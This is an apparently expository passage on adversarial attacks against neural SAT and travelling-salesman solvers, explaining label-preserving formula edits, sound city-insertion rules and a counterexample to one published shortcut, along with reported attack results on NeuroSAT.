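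Sound and efficient edits are also limited in which formulas they can reach, however many seeds there are. If a seed has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, then the seed, that proof and the list of edits together form a short proof that the changed formula is unsatisfiable. So a reasonably short chain of these edits cannot turn seeds with short proofs into an unsatisfiable formula that has no short proof of any kind. To test a model on such formulas, an attacker must first use a solver to label some of them.

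Geisler and colleagues also apply the theorem to small samples, arguing that a sufficiently sparse set of solver-labelled instances has the same defects because a fast generator could have produced it. A fast generator could produce any finite set by printing it out, but that doesn't make the set biased. A random sample of 10,000 formulas from a complete generator measures a model's average accuracy on that generator's output to within about one percentage point, however many formulas exist. The sample will probably miss rare failures, but a search around each seed can find some of them.

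### When the construction gives the answer away

A correct label can still be too easy to guess. The networks that judged whether one database query's results always lie within another's did worse on both solver-labelled test sets than on rewritten pairs. One of those sets contained all 537,477,120 possible pairs in which each query has two conditions. Always answering "no" would score above 90% there, so high accuracy would be little evidence that a network can do the task. The other, the balanced set, contained 250,000 random pairs with ten conditions in the first query and eight in the second. Yehuda and colleagues plot the accuracies on these sets as bars without printing the numbers.

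They conclude that the networks exploited some property of the rewriting, without saying which. The list of rewrites suggests that it may have been query length. If the first query's results lie within the second's, the label "yes" stays correct when the first query gains a condition or the second loses one. If they do not, the label "no" stays correct when the second query gains a condition. Each seed went through a long chain of these rewrites, so the "yes" pairs would tend to end up with a long first query and a short second one, and the "no" pairs with a long second query. A network could then do well by comparing the two lengths.

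Size may also explain part of the drop, because the pairs in the balanced set are at the top of the size range used in training. Testing on new, unrewritten pairs of the usual training sizes, labelled by the solver, would have separated the two explanations.

The generator that Gal and colleagues built in 2026 shows the problem more plainly. To make a formula that is certain to be unsatisfiable, it picks w variables and writes a clause for each of the 2ʷ ways of negating or not negating them. For two variables these are

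(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b).

This is the satisfiable example from earlier with one more clause, (a ∨ ¬b), which rules out the only assignment that worked. In general, every assignment violates exactly one of the 2ʷ clauses. The generator then adds ordinary clauses until the formula is long enough. A chosen assignment satisfies all of these added clauses, so the formula would be satisfiable without the built-in contradiction.

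With three literals per clause, the contradiction consists of eight clauses over the same three variables. A short program can therefore recover the label by looking for three variables that appear together with all eight sign patterns. Every unsatisfiable formula from this generator contains such a trio, and no satisfiable formula can contain one, so the program is always right on the generator's formulas. But it would label almost every ordinary unsatisfiable formula from elsewhere as satisfiable, because eight clauses rarely share the same three variables by chance. A random formula with 100 variables and 426 clauses has 161,700 possible trios, and on average less than one pair of its clauses shares a trio.

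Satisfiable formulas can carry a weaker clue. For a clause with three literals, seven of the eight sign patterns make the clause true under a chosen assignment, and each literal is true in four of those seven. If a generator picks among the seven at random, a variable that the assignment sets to true will appear more often without a "not" than with one. Gal and colleagues reduce such clues by matching the generated formulas to a benchmark in clause length, how often each variable occurs, and how many literals in each clause are true.

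The matching helped. A network trained on 10,000 matched formulas correctly classified 64% of benchmark formulas with 10 to 40 variables, while one trained on unmatched formulas did little better than guessing. Half of the benchmark formulas are satisfiable, so a network that only detected the eight clauses would have scored about 50%, and the one trained on matched formulas must have learned something more. It is unknown whether the built-in contradiction limited its accuracy, though Gal and colleagues warn that models may overfit to regularities of the generator. Avoiding the solver also saved little time at these sizes. Generating a labelled pair with 20 variables took 0.87 milliseconds with CaDiCaL and 0.71 without it.

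Editing a solver-labelled seed does not require adding a ready-made contradiction, because an unsatisfiable seed already contains one. The edits can still leave traces of the label, since Geisler and colleagues use different rules for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. These traces do no harm when they attack a network whose training included no edited formulas, but a network trained on edited formulas could learn to infer the label from them.

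## Edits to logical formulas that leave the answer known

Each clause of a formula is a requirement, and each literal in the clause is one way to meet it. Adding a literal or deleting a clause therefore makes a formula easier to satisfy, while deleting a literal or adding a clause makes it harder. An edit that makes a satisfiable formula easier to satisfy cannot change its label, and neither can one that makes an unsatisfiable formula harder to satisfy. Geisler and colleagues use this in their Proposition 1, which gives one rule for editing satisfiable formulas and two for unsatisfiable ones. Under all three rules, h returns the seed's label, so the rules only need to specify which edits G may contain.

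### Satisfiable seeds

Suppose an assignment Y satisfies the seed formula. The attacker may add and remove literals freely as long as every clause still contains at least one literal that Y makes true, because Y then satisfies the changed formula too. The attacker can remove a clause's only true literal after adding another one.

Take the formula

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c)

with a true, b false and c true. This assignment makes one literal true in each clause: a, then c, then ¬b. The rule allows the attacker to remove b from the first clause. Removing ¬b from the third clause as well would leave (a) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬c). Then a has to be true, so the second clause requires c, which the third clause rules out. The rule forbids this edit because the third clause would keep only ¬c, which is false under Y.

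The rule also forbids removing ¬b alone, even though the resulting formula, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬c), is still true when b is true and the other two variables are false. The rule is therefore sufficient for keeping the label but not necessary. Removing any one of the original formula's six literals would keep the label, but the rule allows only three of those deletions. The original formula has exactly two satisfying assignments, Y and its opposite. An attacker who knew both could allow any edit after which at least one of them still satisfies the formula, which would permit removing ¬b alone but not b and ¬b together. But the attacker would have to find the extra assignments first, and a large formula may have very many.

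With an unlimited budget, the attacker can use the rule to produce any formula that Y satisfies, provided the formula uses the same variables as the seed and has no more clauses. Three variables allow 26 clauses, excluding the empty clause and those that contain both a variable and its negation. Y satisfies 19 of them, and the attacker can turn each clause of the example into any of these 19.

The rule cannot reach satisfiable formulas that Y does not satisfy, but for every such formula that NeuroSAT wrongly rejects, there is one of the same size that the rule can reach and NeuroSAT also wrongly rejects. Reversing the sign of a variable everywhere in a formula does not affect whether the formula is satisfiable, and Selsam and colleagues designed NeuroSAT so that its output does not change either. If NeuroSAT wrongly rejects a formula that the rule cannot reach, reversing the variables on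 which that formula's satisfying assignment differs from Y gives a formula that Y does satisfy, and NeuroSAT wrongly rejects this one as well. The new formula may, however, fall outside any sensible budget.

### Deleting literals from unsatisfiable seeds

When the seed formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker may remove any literals as long as every clause keeps at least one. Every assignment leaves some clause of the seed without a true literal. Deleting literals from that clause cannot give it one, so the edited formula is also unsatisfiable.

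The proviso is needed because Geisler and colleagues count an empty clause as true, although logicians normally count it as false, as in the resolution proofs described earlier. Under their convention, emptying a clause has the same effect as deleting it, which removes a requirement and may make the formula satisfiable. Under the normal one, emptying a clause would make the formula unsatisfiable, so the rule would need no proviso. The proviso keeps every clause non-empty, so the label is right under either convention.

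Take again the unsatisfiable formula

(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b).

Removing b from the first clause leaves (a). The formula is still unsatisfiable because a must be true, and the last two clauses then require b to be both true and false. Removing a as well would empty the first clause. If that clause counts as true, setting both variables to false satisfies the other three clauses.

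Adding a literal to a clause of an unsatisfiable formula is not safe, because it can make the formula satisfiable. *HardCore Generation* (2024), which describes a method for producing hard unsatisfiable formulas, illustrates this with the same four clauses. With c added to the first clause, the formula is true when a and b are false and c is true.

The deletion rule can produce far fewer formulas than the rule for satisfiable seeds. Each two-literal clause has three non-empty versions, so the four clauses give 3⁴ = 81 formulas, including the seed, and none contains a new variable. Heavy deletion also makes the contradiction obvious. Once every clause has only one literal, the formula can be unsatisfiable only if some variable appears both with and without a "not", which a short program can detect immediately.

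### Adding clauses to unsatisfiable seeds

The other rule for unsatisfiable seeds lets the attacker add, remove and change clauses as long as some contradictory subset stays in place. The changed formula is still unsatisfiable because no assignment can satisfy that subset. For example, any clause could be added to the four above, even one with new variables such as (c ∨ d), without making the formula satisfiable.

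An attacker can change more clauses when the known contradictory subset is smaller. Removing b turns the four clauses into (a), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ b) and (¬a ∨ ¬b). The second is redundant because the other three already contradict each other. An attacker who knows this may add c to the second clause or delete it, while one who knows only that the four clauses are contradictory together has to leave them all alone.

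With unlimited edits, this rule can produce every formula that contains the known subset, and no others. All of these formulas share one contradiction, so a network that reliably detected it would answer correctly every time. The rule mainly tests whether irrelevant clauses can make a network miss a contradiction it has already detected.

The added clauses can make the formula easier to solve, though. If a large formula already contains three of the four clauses above, adding the missing one gives it a tiny contradiction. The label stays correct, but a solver can ignore the original, harder contradiction. *HardCore Generation* calls this loss of difficulty "hardness collapse". Its remedy is to repeatedly find the easy contradiction and break it by adding a literal to one of its clauses. The label is guaranteed to stay correct only if a contradictory subset taken from the seed survives all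 the repairs.

As noted earlier, a reasonably short chain of such edits cannot turn an easily proved contradiction into one with no short proof. The two rules for unsatisfiable seeds cannot even lengthen the shortest resolution proof, provided the attacker keeps the original clauses when adding new ones. Adding clauses leaves the seed's proof valid. Deleting literals shortens the clauses, but the same steps still work, and some become unnecessary.

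### What it costs to check an edit

To check an edit to a satisfiable formula, a program tests whether the assignment Y still satisfies it. NeuroSAT's 40-variable test formulas have almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, so this takes at most about a thousand look-ups. When literals are deleted from an unsatisfiable formula, the program only needs to count the literals left in each clause, and the seed's label is the only certificate required.

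The attack itself requires more computation, because it considers every literal for every clause. With n variables, m clauses and s steps, Geisler and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of n × m × s operations. For 40 variables, 200 clauses and 500 steps, this product is four million, which is little work for a computer.

The clause-adding rule is more demanding because the attacker must know a contradictory subset. A solver can supply one after proving the seed unsatisfiable. In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, Selsam and Bjørner passed each proof to the program DRAT-trim, which identifies the original clauses that the proof used. These clauses are contradictory on their own. According to *HardCore Generation*, such conventional methods can take hundreds of seconds, and its generator would need to run them hundreds of times for each formula.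 The paper therefore trains a graph neural network to predict the subset. This is a reasonable way to generate data quickly, but an attacker who relied on such a prediction could no longer prove that the label is correct.

Checking that the subset has no superfluous clause is harder still. *On the computational complexity of read once resolution decidability in 2CNF formulas* (2016) notes that recognising such a minimal subset is complete for the class Dᴾ, whose problems combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here the coNP question is whether the subset is unsatisfiable, and the NP question is whether removing any one clause makes it satisfiable.

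Geisler and colleagues avoid the search by keeping all the original clauses and only adding new ones. The original clauses are known from the seed's label to contradict each other, so the attacker needs neither a proof nor a smaller contradictory subset. However, the attack cannot alter even the clauses that are unnecessary for the contradiction.

### Transformations that work without a label

Other researchers have used answer-preserving edits to train neural solvers rather than attack them. In *Augment with Care*, Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2022) applied contrastive learning to unsolved formulas. They made two altered versions of each formula and trained a network to represent those two similarly and versions of other formulas differently. A simple classifier, trained on a few labelled formulas, then predicted satisfiability from these representations. Because the edits could not depend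 on the label, they had to preserve the answer for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and the paper lists six that do.

| Transformation | Edit | Why the answer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Unit propagation | Where a clause consists of one literal, delete the other clauses containing it and remove its negation from the rest | The literal has to be true |
| Adding a unit literal | Add a new literal as a clause of its own, put its negation into some old clauses, and create new clauses containing it | The new literal has to be true, so its negation helps no clause and the new clauses hold |
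| Pure literal elimination | Where a variable appears with only one sign, delete every clause containing it | Giving the variable that sign satisfies those clauses and affects no others |
| Subsumption | Delete a clause that contains all the literals of another | Whatever satisfies the shorter clause satisfies the longer one |
| Resolution | Add the clause that two old clauses yield by resolution | The new clause follows from the old ones |
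| Variable elimination | Resolve every clause containing x with every clause containing ¬x, and replace the old clauses with the results | The results are satisfiable together exactly when the old clauses are |

Variable elimination also preserves satisfiability, but the proof is longer. Suppose an assignment to the other variables satisfies all the new clauses. If some old clause containing x had no other true literal, and some old clause containing ¬x had none either, resolving the two would give a new clause with no true literal, a contradiction. So at least one of the two groups of old clauses is satisfied whatever the value of x, and x can take the value that satisfies the other group. Conversely, the new clauses follow from the old ones. Repeated elimination can make a formula grow exponentially, so Duan and colleagues eliminate only a few variables.

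These transformations must follow the normal convention that an empty clause is false. Resolving (a) with (¬a) gives an empty clause, and if that counted as true, eliminating a from (a) ∧ (¬a) would turn a contradiction into a satisfiable formula.

Edits that preserve a formula's answer don't require knowing that answer, so they also allow a weaker test on unsolved formulas. If a network gives different answers to a formula and its edited version, one answer must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

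Renaming variables, reordering clauses and reversing a variable's sign everywhere are also safe. If the attacker needs a full satisfying assignment and not just a label, h must change with the formula. For example, *NSNet* (2022) notes that reversing a variable's sign also reverses its value in the assignment. *Reformulation-Contrastive Learning for Mixed Integer Programs* (2026) applies the same edit to optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, replacing a 0-or-1 variable x with 1 − x. These edits are of little use against networks designed to be unaffected by them. None of the three changes NeuroSAT's output, and Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025) prove in *MILP-SAT-GNN* that their network's output does not depend on the order of clauses and variables.

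### Random graph edits

General methods for contrastive learning on graphs delete or add parts at random. Duan and colleagues adapted four such edits to formulas. Dropping a clause keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable but can make an unsatisfiable one satisfiable. Dropping a variable deletes its literals, which keeps an unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable if no clause becomes empty but can make a satisfiable one unsatisfiable. Adding and removing random links between literals and clauses, or keeping only the part of the graph that a random walk visits, can change the answer in either direction.

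They compared the two kinds of edit on four types of random formula with 10 or 20 variables, using 100 labelled formulas to train each classifier. Depending on the type of formula, accuracy was between 86.0% and 96.9% with the best pair of safe edits and between 54.4% and 70.0% with the best pair of random graph edits. They also compared adding resolution clauses with adding the same number of random clauses. On formulas from NeuroSAT's generator, accuracy was 86.4% with resolution clauses and 55.6% with random ones. False matches between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas probably explain much of this gap, but some of it may arise because resolution clauses also show the network which conclusions follow from a formula.

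On one type of formula, no single safe edit was enough to bring accuracy above 60%. Duan and colleagues got much better results from adding resolution clauses when they then deleted subsumed clauses. Without the deletion, both versions contained the entire original formula, so the network could match them by finding the shared part.

An edit that preserves the answer can also make the problem much easier to solve. Li, Guo and Si (2023), in *G4SATBench*, added clauses that an exact solver had learned during its search. These clauses follow from the formula, so the label stays correct, but obtaining them requires running a solver. Networks trained on the enlarged formulas predicted satisfiability much better on such formulas than networks trained on the originals. Conventional search also needed only a few steps to solve the enlarged formulas. Duan and colleagues checked their own edits for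 this problem and found that a conventional solver needed about as many decisions after the edits as before.

Li and colleagues also tried contrastive training with the learned clauses, which changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction. Each of their training sets had 80,000 labelled pairs of formulas, whereas Duan and colleagues saw the largest gains when labels were scarce, so the two results may be compatible.

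## Adding cities to a route without losing the shortest tour

In the attacks on formulas, h only has to return the seed's label. For routes, h has to return a new shortest tour, which takes more work. Geisler and colleagues construct this tour by inserting the new city between two consecutive cities on the seed's shortest tour. They add a city only where they can prove that the result is the shortest tour of the larger map.

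### The insertion cost

Write d(A, B) for the distance between cities A and B. If a tour runs directly from A to B, sending it through a new city Z on the way adds

d(A, Z) + d(B, Z) − d(A, B)

to its length. This is the insertion cost of Z between A and B, and one can compute it for any two cities, whether or not the tour links them. With straight-line distances it is zero when Z lies on the line between A and B, and it grows as Z moves away from that line.

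Inserting a new city into the shortest tour where it adds the least length does not always produce the new shortest tour. *Reoptimizing the traveling salesman problem* (Archetti, Bertazzi and Speranza, 2003) shows that the resulting tour can be up to one and a half times as long as the shortest one. It also proves that finding the new shortest tour is NP-hard even when the old one is known, and that the same is true after removing a city.

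Ausiello, Escoffier and colleagues (*Reoptimization of minimum and maximum traveling salesman's tours*, 2005) lowered the worst case for one new city from 3/2 to 4/3 times the shortest tour. They also run Christofides' algorithm, which builds a tour from scratch and guarantees 3/2 on its own, and keep the shorter of the two tours. With k new cities, their guarantee is 3/2 − 1/(4k + 2), or about 1.45 for five. These results assume the triangle inequality, meaning that no detour is shorter than the direct route. Without it, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP.

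A tour that might be a third too long can't serve as a label. The general problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, an efficient h is possible only if G restricts where new cities may go. The alternative is to solve each changed map again. *Beyond Solving* (2026) does this to study whether the internal representations of neural route-finders can predict which city's removal would shorten a tour most. It labels each map by running a solver once for every city that could be removed.

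### When the cheapest place is provably right

Proposition 2 of Geisler and colleagues gives a condition under which cheapest insertion always works. Let P and Q be neighbours on a shortest tour of the seed. If inserting the new city Z between P and Q adds strictly less length than inserting it between any other pair of cities, the result is a shortest tour of the new map.

Because the condition applies to "every other pair" of cities, it is much stricter than one that compares only the links of the tour. A tour of 40 cities has 40 links, but the cities form 780 pairs.

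For the proof, let L be the length of the shortest tour of the old cities and L′ the length of the shortest tour that also visits Z.

1. Take a shortest tour of the new map, and let R and S be the cities just before and after Z. Delete Z and link R to S. This gives a tour of the old cities, so its length is at least L. Therefore L′ is at least L plus the insertion cost between R and S.
2. Take the seed's shortest tour and insert Z between P and Q. This gives a tour of the new map, so L′ is at most L plus the insertion cost between P and Q.
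3. Together, these two bounds mean that the cost between R and S is no higher than the cost between P and Q. Every other pair has a higher cost, so R and S must be P and Q.
4. By step 1, L′ is therefore at least L plus the cost between P and Q. By step 2 it is at most that. The two are equal, so the tour built in step 2 is a shortest tour.

The published proof ends with the contradiction in step 3, which shows where Z belongs but not that the other cities can keep their old order. Step 4 is needed to show that. The last step also shows that the condition is slightly stricter than necessary. If another pair ties with P and Q, the tour built in step 2 is still a shortest tour, though there may be another with Z elsewhere.

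The proof doesn't depend on geometry or the triangle inequality, so it holds for travel times and fares as well as distances. It requires that a tour stay valid when a stop is removed or added. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method is hard to extend to more complicated routing problems, such as planning for delivery vehicles with limited capacity. In that problem, removing a customer always leaves a valid plan, but adding one can overload the vehicle that passes between P and Q, which makes step 2 fail. The same four steps still work if that vehicle has enough room, the distances obey the triangle inequality, and vehicles are allowed to stay unused.

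On a map with straight-line distances, there is always somewhere to put a new city. If the city lies on a link of the tour, inserting it there adds no length, while inserting it between any two cities whose connecting line misses it makes the tour longer. A small region around almost any point on a link therefore meets the condition. But the permitted cities tend to lie close to the existing route, and the old cities always keep their order. An attack therefore cannot produce a map on which one new city changes the whole shortest tour, although a neural solver may reorganise its own tour in response to a permitted city.

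Checking the condition takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of cities. The networks under attack already process every pair of cities, so the check takes about as much computation as one run of the network.

### Seed tours that are slightly too long

The Concorde tours used as seeds may be slightly longer than the shortest tour that Proposition 2 assumes. One possible reason is that Concorde works only with whole-number distances, so distances between random points have to be scaled up and rounded first. If the distances keep six decimal places, this rounding can make Concorde's tour of 40 cities at most 0.00004 longer than the shortest.

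If the seed's tour is not the shortest, adding a city does not increase the error. Suppose the seed's tour has length L + e, where e is the excess over the shortest length, and Z meets the condition for two neighbours P and Q on that tour. Inserting Z between them adds some length c, giving a tour of length L + e + c. Step 1 of the proof uses only the true shortest tours, so L′ is still at least L + c, and the new tour is at most e too long. For example, if the shortest tour has length 5, the seed's tour has length 5.02 and the new city adds 0.1, the labelled tour has length 5.12 and the true optimum is at least 5.10. The excess can shrink if P and Q are neighbours on the seed's tour but not on a shortest one.

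The 2% margin in the decision network's questions further protects against wrong labels. A "yes" label is always correct because the reference tour meets the target, and a "no" label is correct as long as the reference tour is less than about 2% longer than the shortest tour.

### A square with one new city

The shortest tour of four cities at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), follows the sides and has length 4. The table gives the lengths added by inserting each of two possible new cities, both at x = 0.5 but at different heights.

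| Pair of corners | Z = (0.5, 0.1) | Z = (0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom side | 0.020 | 0.166 |
| Either diagonal | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| Left or right side | 0.539 | 0.443 |
| Top side | 1.059 | 0.720 |

At height 0.1 the bottom side is the cheapest pair of all. Proposition 2 applies, and the new shortest tour has length 4.020.

At height 0.3, the city Z is so close to both diagonals that inserting it into either one adds less length than inserting it into the bottom side, so the condition fails. The bottom side is still the right place, because Z can be inserted into a diagonal only if the tour uses that diagonal, and any tour of the corners that does so has a length of at least 4.828. Inserting Z there would give 4.857, while inserting it into the bottom side gives 4.166. Along this vertical line, the condition accepts new cities only up to a height of about 0.19, although the bottom side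 remains the right place up to the centre.

### Adding several cities

Corollary 1 extends the method to several new cities by adding them one at a time. After the first city is added, the enlarged tour becomes the new seed tour, and the second city must meet the condition on the enlarged map, where the first counts as an ordinary city. Every tour in this chain is a shortest tour, including the last. By the same argument, an imperfect seed tour's excess does not build up over five insertions.

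The order in which cities are added can matter. On the empty square, a new city at (0.25, 0.12) fails because inserting it adds 0.037 to the bottom side and only 0.019 to a diagonal. If the attacker first adds a city at (0.5, 0.1), the tour gains a link from the corner (0, 0) to that city. Inserting (0.25, 0.12) into this link adds 0.018, just less than on the diagonal, so it now passes, and the tour of six cities has length 4.038.

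During an attack, all the new cities move at once. Geisler and colleagues give them a fixed order and check each against the original cities and the earlier new ones. Later cities don't affect the checks of earlier ones, so all the checks can run in parallel. If a step pushes a city out of its permitted region, the attack moves it, up to three times per step, to reduce the difference between its cost at P and Q and the lowest cost at any other pair. Any city that still breaks the condition is left out of the map the next time the network runs.

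For the proof to hold, each city must pass its check on the map that the network receives. In the example above, dropping (0.5, 0.1) would invalidate the check for (0.25, 0.12), so the attacker has to repeat the later checks whenever an earlier city is dropped.

### Ignoring pairs that no shortest tour can use

The city at (0.5, 0.3) failed because the comparison included the square's diagonals, which no shortest tour would follow. Corollary 2 excludes any pair of cities that are both on the map's convex hull (the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the cities) but not next to each other on it. This leaves only the square's four sides, so (0.5, 0.3) passes and its tour of length 4.166 is the label.

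This shortcut relies on the fact that a shortest tour in the plane never crosses itself. Deineko, van Dal and Rote (1992), in *The Convex-Hull-and-Line Traveling Salesman Problem*, trace this observation to a 1956 paper by Merrill Flood and give a short proof. Suppose a tour uses the links p–r and q–s, which cross at a point v. By the triangle inequality, p–v–q is at least as long as p–q, and r–v–s is at least as long as r–s. So the two crossing links are longer together than p–q and r–s, unless all four points lie on one line. By the same argument, they are also longer together than p–s and q–r. Replacing the crossing links with one of these two pairs always leaves a single tour, so a tour that crosses itself can be shortened.

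A shortest tour therefore visits the hull cities in their order around the hull. Suppose Z lies inside the hull. If its neighbours R and S on the new shortest tour were both hull cities but not next to each other on the hull, the tour would pass between them through Z and skip the hull cities that separate them, which breaks the order. So R and S can never be one of the ignored pairs, and the proof of Proposition 2 works without checking those pairs.

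Corollary 2 needs more than the triangle inequality. Geisler and colleagues state it for every "metric" problem, meaning any distances that obey that inequality, and call the absence of crossings a direct consequence of the inequality. Deineko and colleagues note that the argument also uses a "linearity property", which requires that if v lies on the straight line from p to r, the distances from p to v and from v to r add up to the distance from p to r. Straight-line and city-block distances have this property, but travel times may not. Suppose a square town has a tunnel along each diagonal, with no junction where the tunnels cross, and driving a diagonal takes one minute while driving a side takes two. These times obey the triangle inequality. The drive around the sides takes eight minutes, but a tour that uses both tunnels and two opposite sides takes six, and it crosses itself. For such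 travel times, only the full test of Proposition 2 is safe.

### New cities outside the hull

Geisler and colleagues use straight-line distances in their experiments, so tunnels are not a concern there. But the argument for Corollary 2 also works only if Z lies inside the hull, which the corollary does not require. A new city outside the hull becomes a hull city and can push old hull cities into the interior. Two cities that were far apart on the old hull can then become the natural neighbours of Z.

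The following counterexample is not from any of these papers, but it can be checked with a calculator. It starts with four old cities in a long, flat kite: R (−1, 0), M (0, 0.05), S (1, 0) and T (0, −0.1). All four are on the hull, and the shortest tour, R–M–S–T, follows the hull and has length 4.012. The new city, Z, is at (−0.1, 0.5), well above the kite.

| Pair | Position on the old hull | Insertion cost of Z |
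|---|---|---|
| R and M | adjacent | 0.489 |
| T and R | adjacent | 0.633 |
| M and S | adjacent | 0.668 |
| S and T | adjacent | 0.812 |
| R and S | opposite | 0.238 |
| M and T | opposite | 0.919 |

Corollary 2 leaves out the two opposite pairs. Among the remaining pairs, R and M have the lowest insertion cost, so Z passes the test and the labelled tour is R–Z–M–S–T, with a length of 4.502. But the tour R–Z–S–M–T is shorter, with a length of 4.394. Once Z is added, M lies inside the new hull, and it is shorter to go from R through Z to S and visit M on the way back. Proposition 2 correctly rejects Z, because R and S have a lower insertion cost than R and M.

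The label is about 2.45% too long, which is enough to invalidate both kinds of test. A route-finder that returned the true shortest tour would have an optimality gap of −2.4%, and a link-by-link loss would count its correct links as errors. For the decision network, a target 2% below the supposed optimum would be 4.412. A tour within that target exists, so the correct answer is "yes", but the label would be "no".

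Scaled to half its size, this map fits inside the unit square where Geisler and colleagues place their cities, and their published algorithm can add new cities anywhere in that square. Classical results on random points imply that, on average, more than a third of a square lies outside the hull of 20 random cities and nearly a quarter lies outside the hull of 40. Most positions outside the hull may cause no error, and Geisler and colleagues report that they also confirmed the soundness of their perturbation models empirically. But such a check can easily miss failures that occur on only a few maps, whereas an attack tends to find them. It is unknown how many of the published attacks used a wrong label, if any did.

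The gap in the corollary persists in later work. Zhou and colleagues restated the shortcut and its justification in 2024, again without requiring Z to lie inside the hull. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still describes the insertion method as efficient and sound. That is true of Proposition 2, but the shortcut is stated for more maps than its proof covers.

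Corollary 2 is safe for straight-line distances if Z lies inside the hull. If Z lies outside, the attacker can use the full test, or redraw the hull with Z included and ignore only pairs that contain a hull city not next to Z. In the kite, R and S are both next to Z on the new hull, so the pair stays in the comparison and the test rejects Z. The attacker can also run Concorde once on each final map to guard against mistakes in the proof or the code.

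## Attacks on neural solvers and what they found

Geisler and colleagues' gradient search made all three networks they tested fail, and NeuroSAT failed most often on satisfiable formulas. In *Robustness of neural networks for combinatorial optimization*, Sommer describes the instances found by such a search as a network's "blind spots" and hopes that knowing them will help researchers build better solvers.

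### Searching among edited formulas

A clause either contains a literal or does not, so edits to a formula are discrete and have no gradient. The attack therefore gives every possible edit a strength between 0 and 1. NeuroSAT can process a partially edited formula because it passes messages along links between literals and clauses, and a link can carry a fraction of a message. For example, a deletion of strength 0.3 leaves the literal linked to its clause at strength 0.7.

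1. Set every edit to 0, which gives the seed formula.
2. Run the network on the partly edited formula and compute how the loss responds to each edit.
3. Strengthen the edits that raise the loss and weaken those that lower it.
4. If the strengths add up to more than the budget, reduce them until they fit.
5. Cancel edits that break the rule, so that every clause keeps a literal that the known assignment makes true.
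6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, 500 times in all, and go back to the strengths that gave the highest loss.
7. Draw 19 ordinary formulas, making each edit with a probability equal to its strength. Build a twentieth from the strongest edits, and keep whichever of the 20 has the highest loss.

The last step is needed because the proofs cover only whole edits. An input with a half-deleted literal is not an actual formula, so a network's failure on it does not show that the network fails on any formula.

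For unsatisfiable seeds, the attack picks one of two other rules at random. The first deletes literals. The second adds 25% more clauses and searches over their contents, keeping their average length the same as in the seed.

### Searching among added cities

City coordinates are continuous, so the attack can move a city by any small amount. It starts with five new cities at random permitted places. It then takes 200 steps against the decision network, or 500 against ConvTSP, which estimates which links belong to the shortest tour. At each step it inserts the permitted new cities into the known tour, runs the network on the enlarged map, and moves the new cities in the direction that raises the loss. For the decision network, it also resets the target to 2% above or below the length of the new tour.

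When a move takes a city out of its permitted region, the attack makes up to three corrective moves to bring it back. These moves use gradient descent on the insertion condition itself, because no simple formula gives the nearest permitted point. Geisler and colleagues rejected the usual alternative, adding a penalty to the loss, because it requires extra runs of the network.

### NeuroSAT under attack

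Selsam and colleagues did not publish NeuroSAT's training data, so Geisler and colleagues trained their own copy on 50,000 formulas from the same generator, each with 10 to 40 variables. The attack could change up to 5% of a formula's literals, or add clauses as described above. The table gives accuracy on an even mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

| Variables | Unedited | Random edits | Attack |
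|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50–100 | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

The attacks lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy mostly on satisfiable formulas. It classified 79% of these correctly before any edits and 74% after random edits. A single gradient step reduced this to 26%, and the full attack reduced it to below 20%. Much smaller edits, changing only 0.2% of the literals, still reduced it to below 50%. In a 40-variable formula with about a thousand literals, that is two literals.

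One published example has only four variables, so anyone can check it by hand. NeuroSAT gave the original formula a 100% chance of being satisfiable and the edited one 0.59%. Yet the edited formula is satisfiable, though only when the first variable is true and the other three are false.

On unedited satisfiable formulas, the network typically reached its answer after about 15 of its 26 rounds of updating. On attacked formulas, it rarely reached the right answer, and it needed more rounds when it did.

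Unsatisfiable formulas were much harder to attack. Deleting literals made the network answer incorrectly in 30% of cases, and the attack needed about 200 steps to reach its full effect. Even on formulas with 50 to 100 variables, accuracy barely fell below 50%. Selsam and colleagues had suggested that NeuroSAT answers "satisfiable" only once it has found a solution. If "unsatisfiable" is its default answer, it can classify an unsatisfiable formula correctly without finding a contradiction, and an attack that disrupts its computation will often leave that answer unchanged.

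The errors that deletion did cause are also odd. NeuroSAT had classified the seed as unsatisfiable and then changed its answer after a deletion, which a consistent solver would never do.

### What the random edits control for

The random baseline applies the same rule as the attack and uses up the same budget, but it picks its edits at random. An attacked formula may be longer than its seed or have clauses of unusual length, and a network might fail for that reason alone. Random edits change the formula's size in the same way, but they lower NeuroSAT's accuracy by less than three percentage points, while the attack lowers it by about 40. Most of the drop must therefore come from the choice of edits.

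The comparison is uneven, though, because the baseline draws one formula, while the attack takes up to 500 steps and then keeps the worst of 20. Geisler and colleagues therefore also counted how many random formulas they had to draw before one matched the loss the attack reached.

| Rule | Budget of 1% | Budget of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Editing satisfiable formulas | 1,257 | 9,532 |
| Deleting literals from unsatisfiable formulas | 749 | 4,854 |

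The counts stopped at 20,000, so the true averages may be higher. Computing a gradient usually takes about twice as long as running the network, so 500 steps of the attack, each of which does both, take about as long as 1,500 random draws. By that estimate, random search takes three to six times as long as the attack at the larger budget, and about as long or less at the smaller one. A tester with a small budget and no access to the network's gradients could therefore find similar failures by drawing many random edits.

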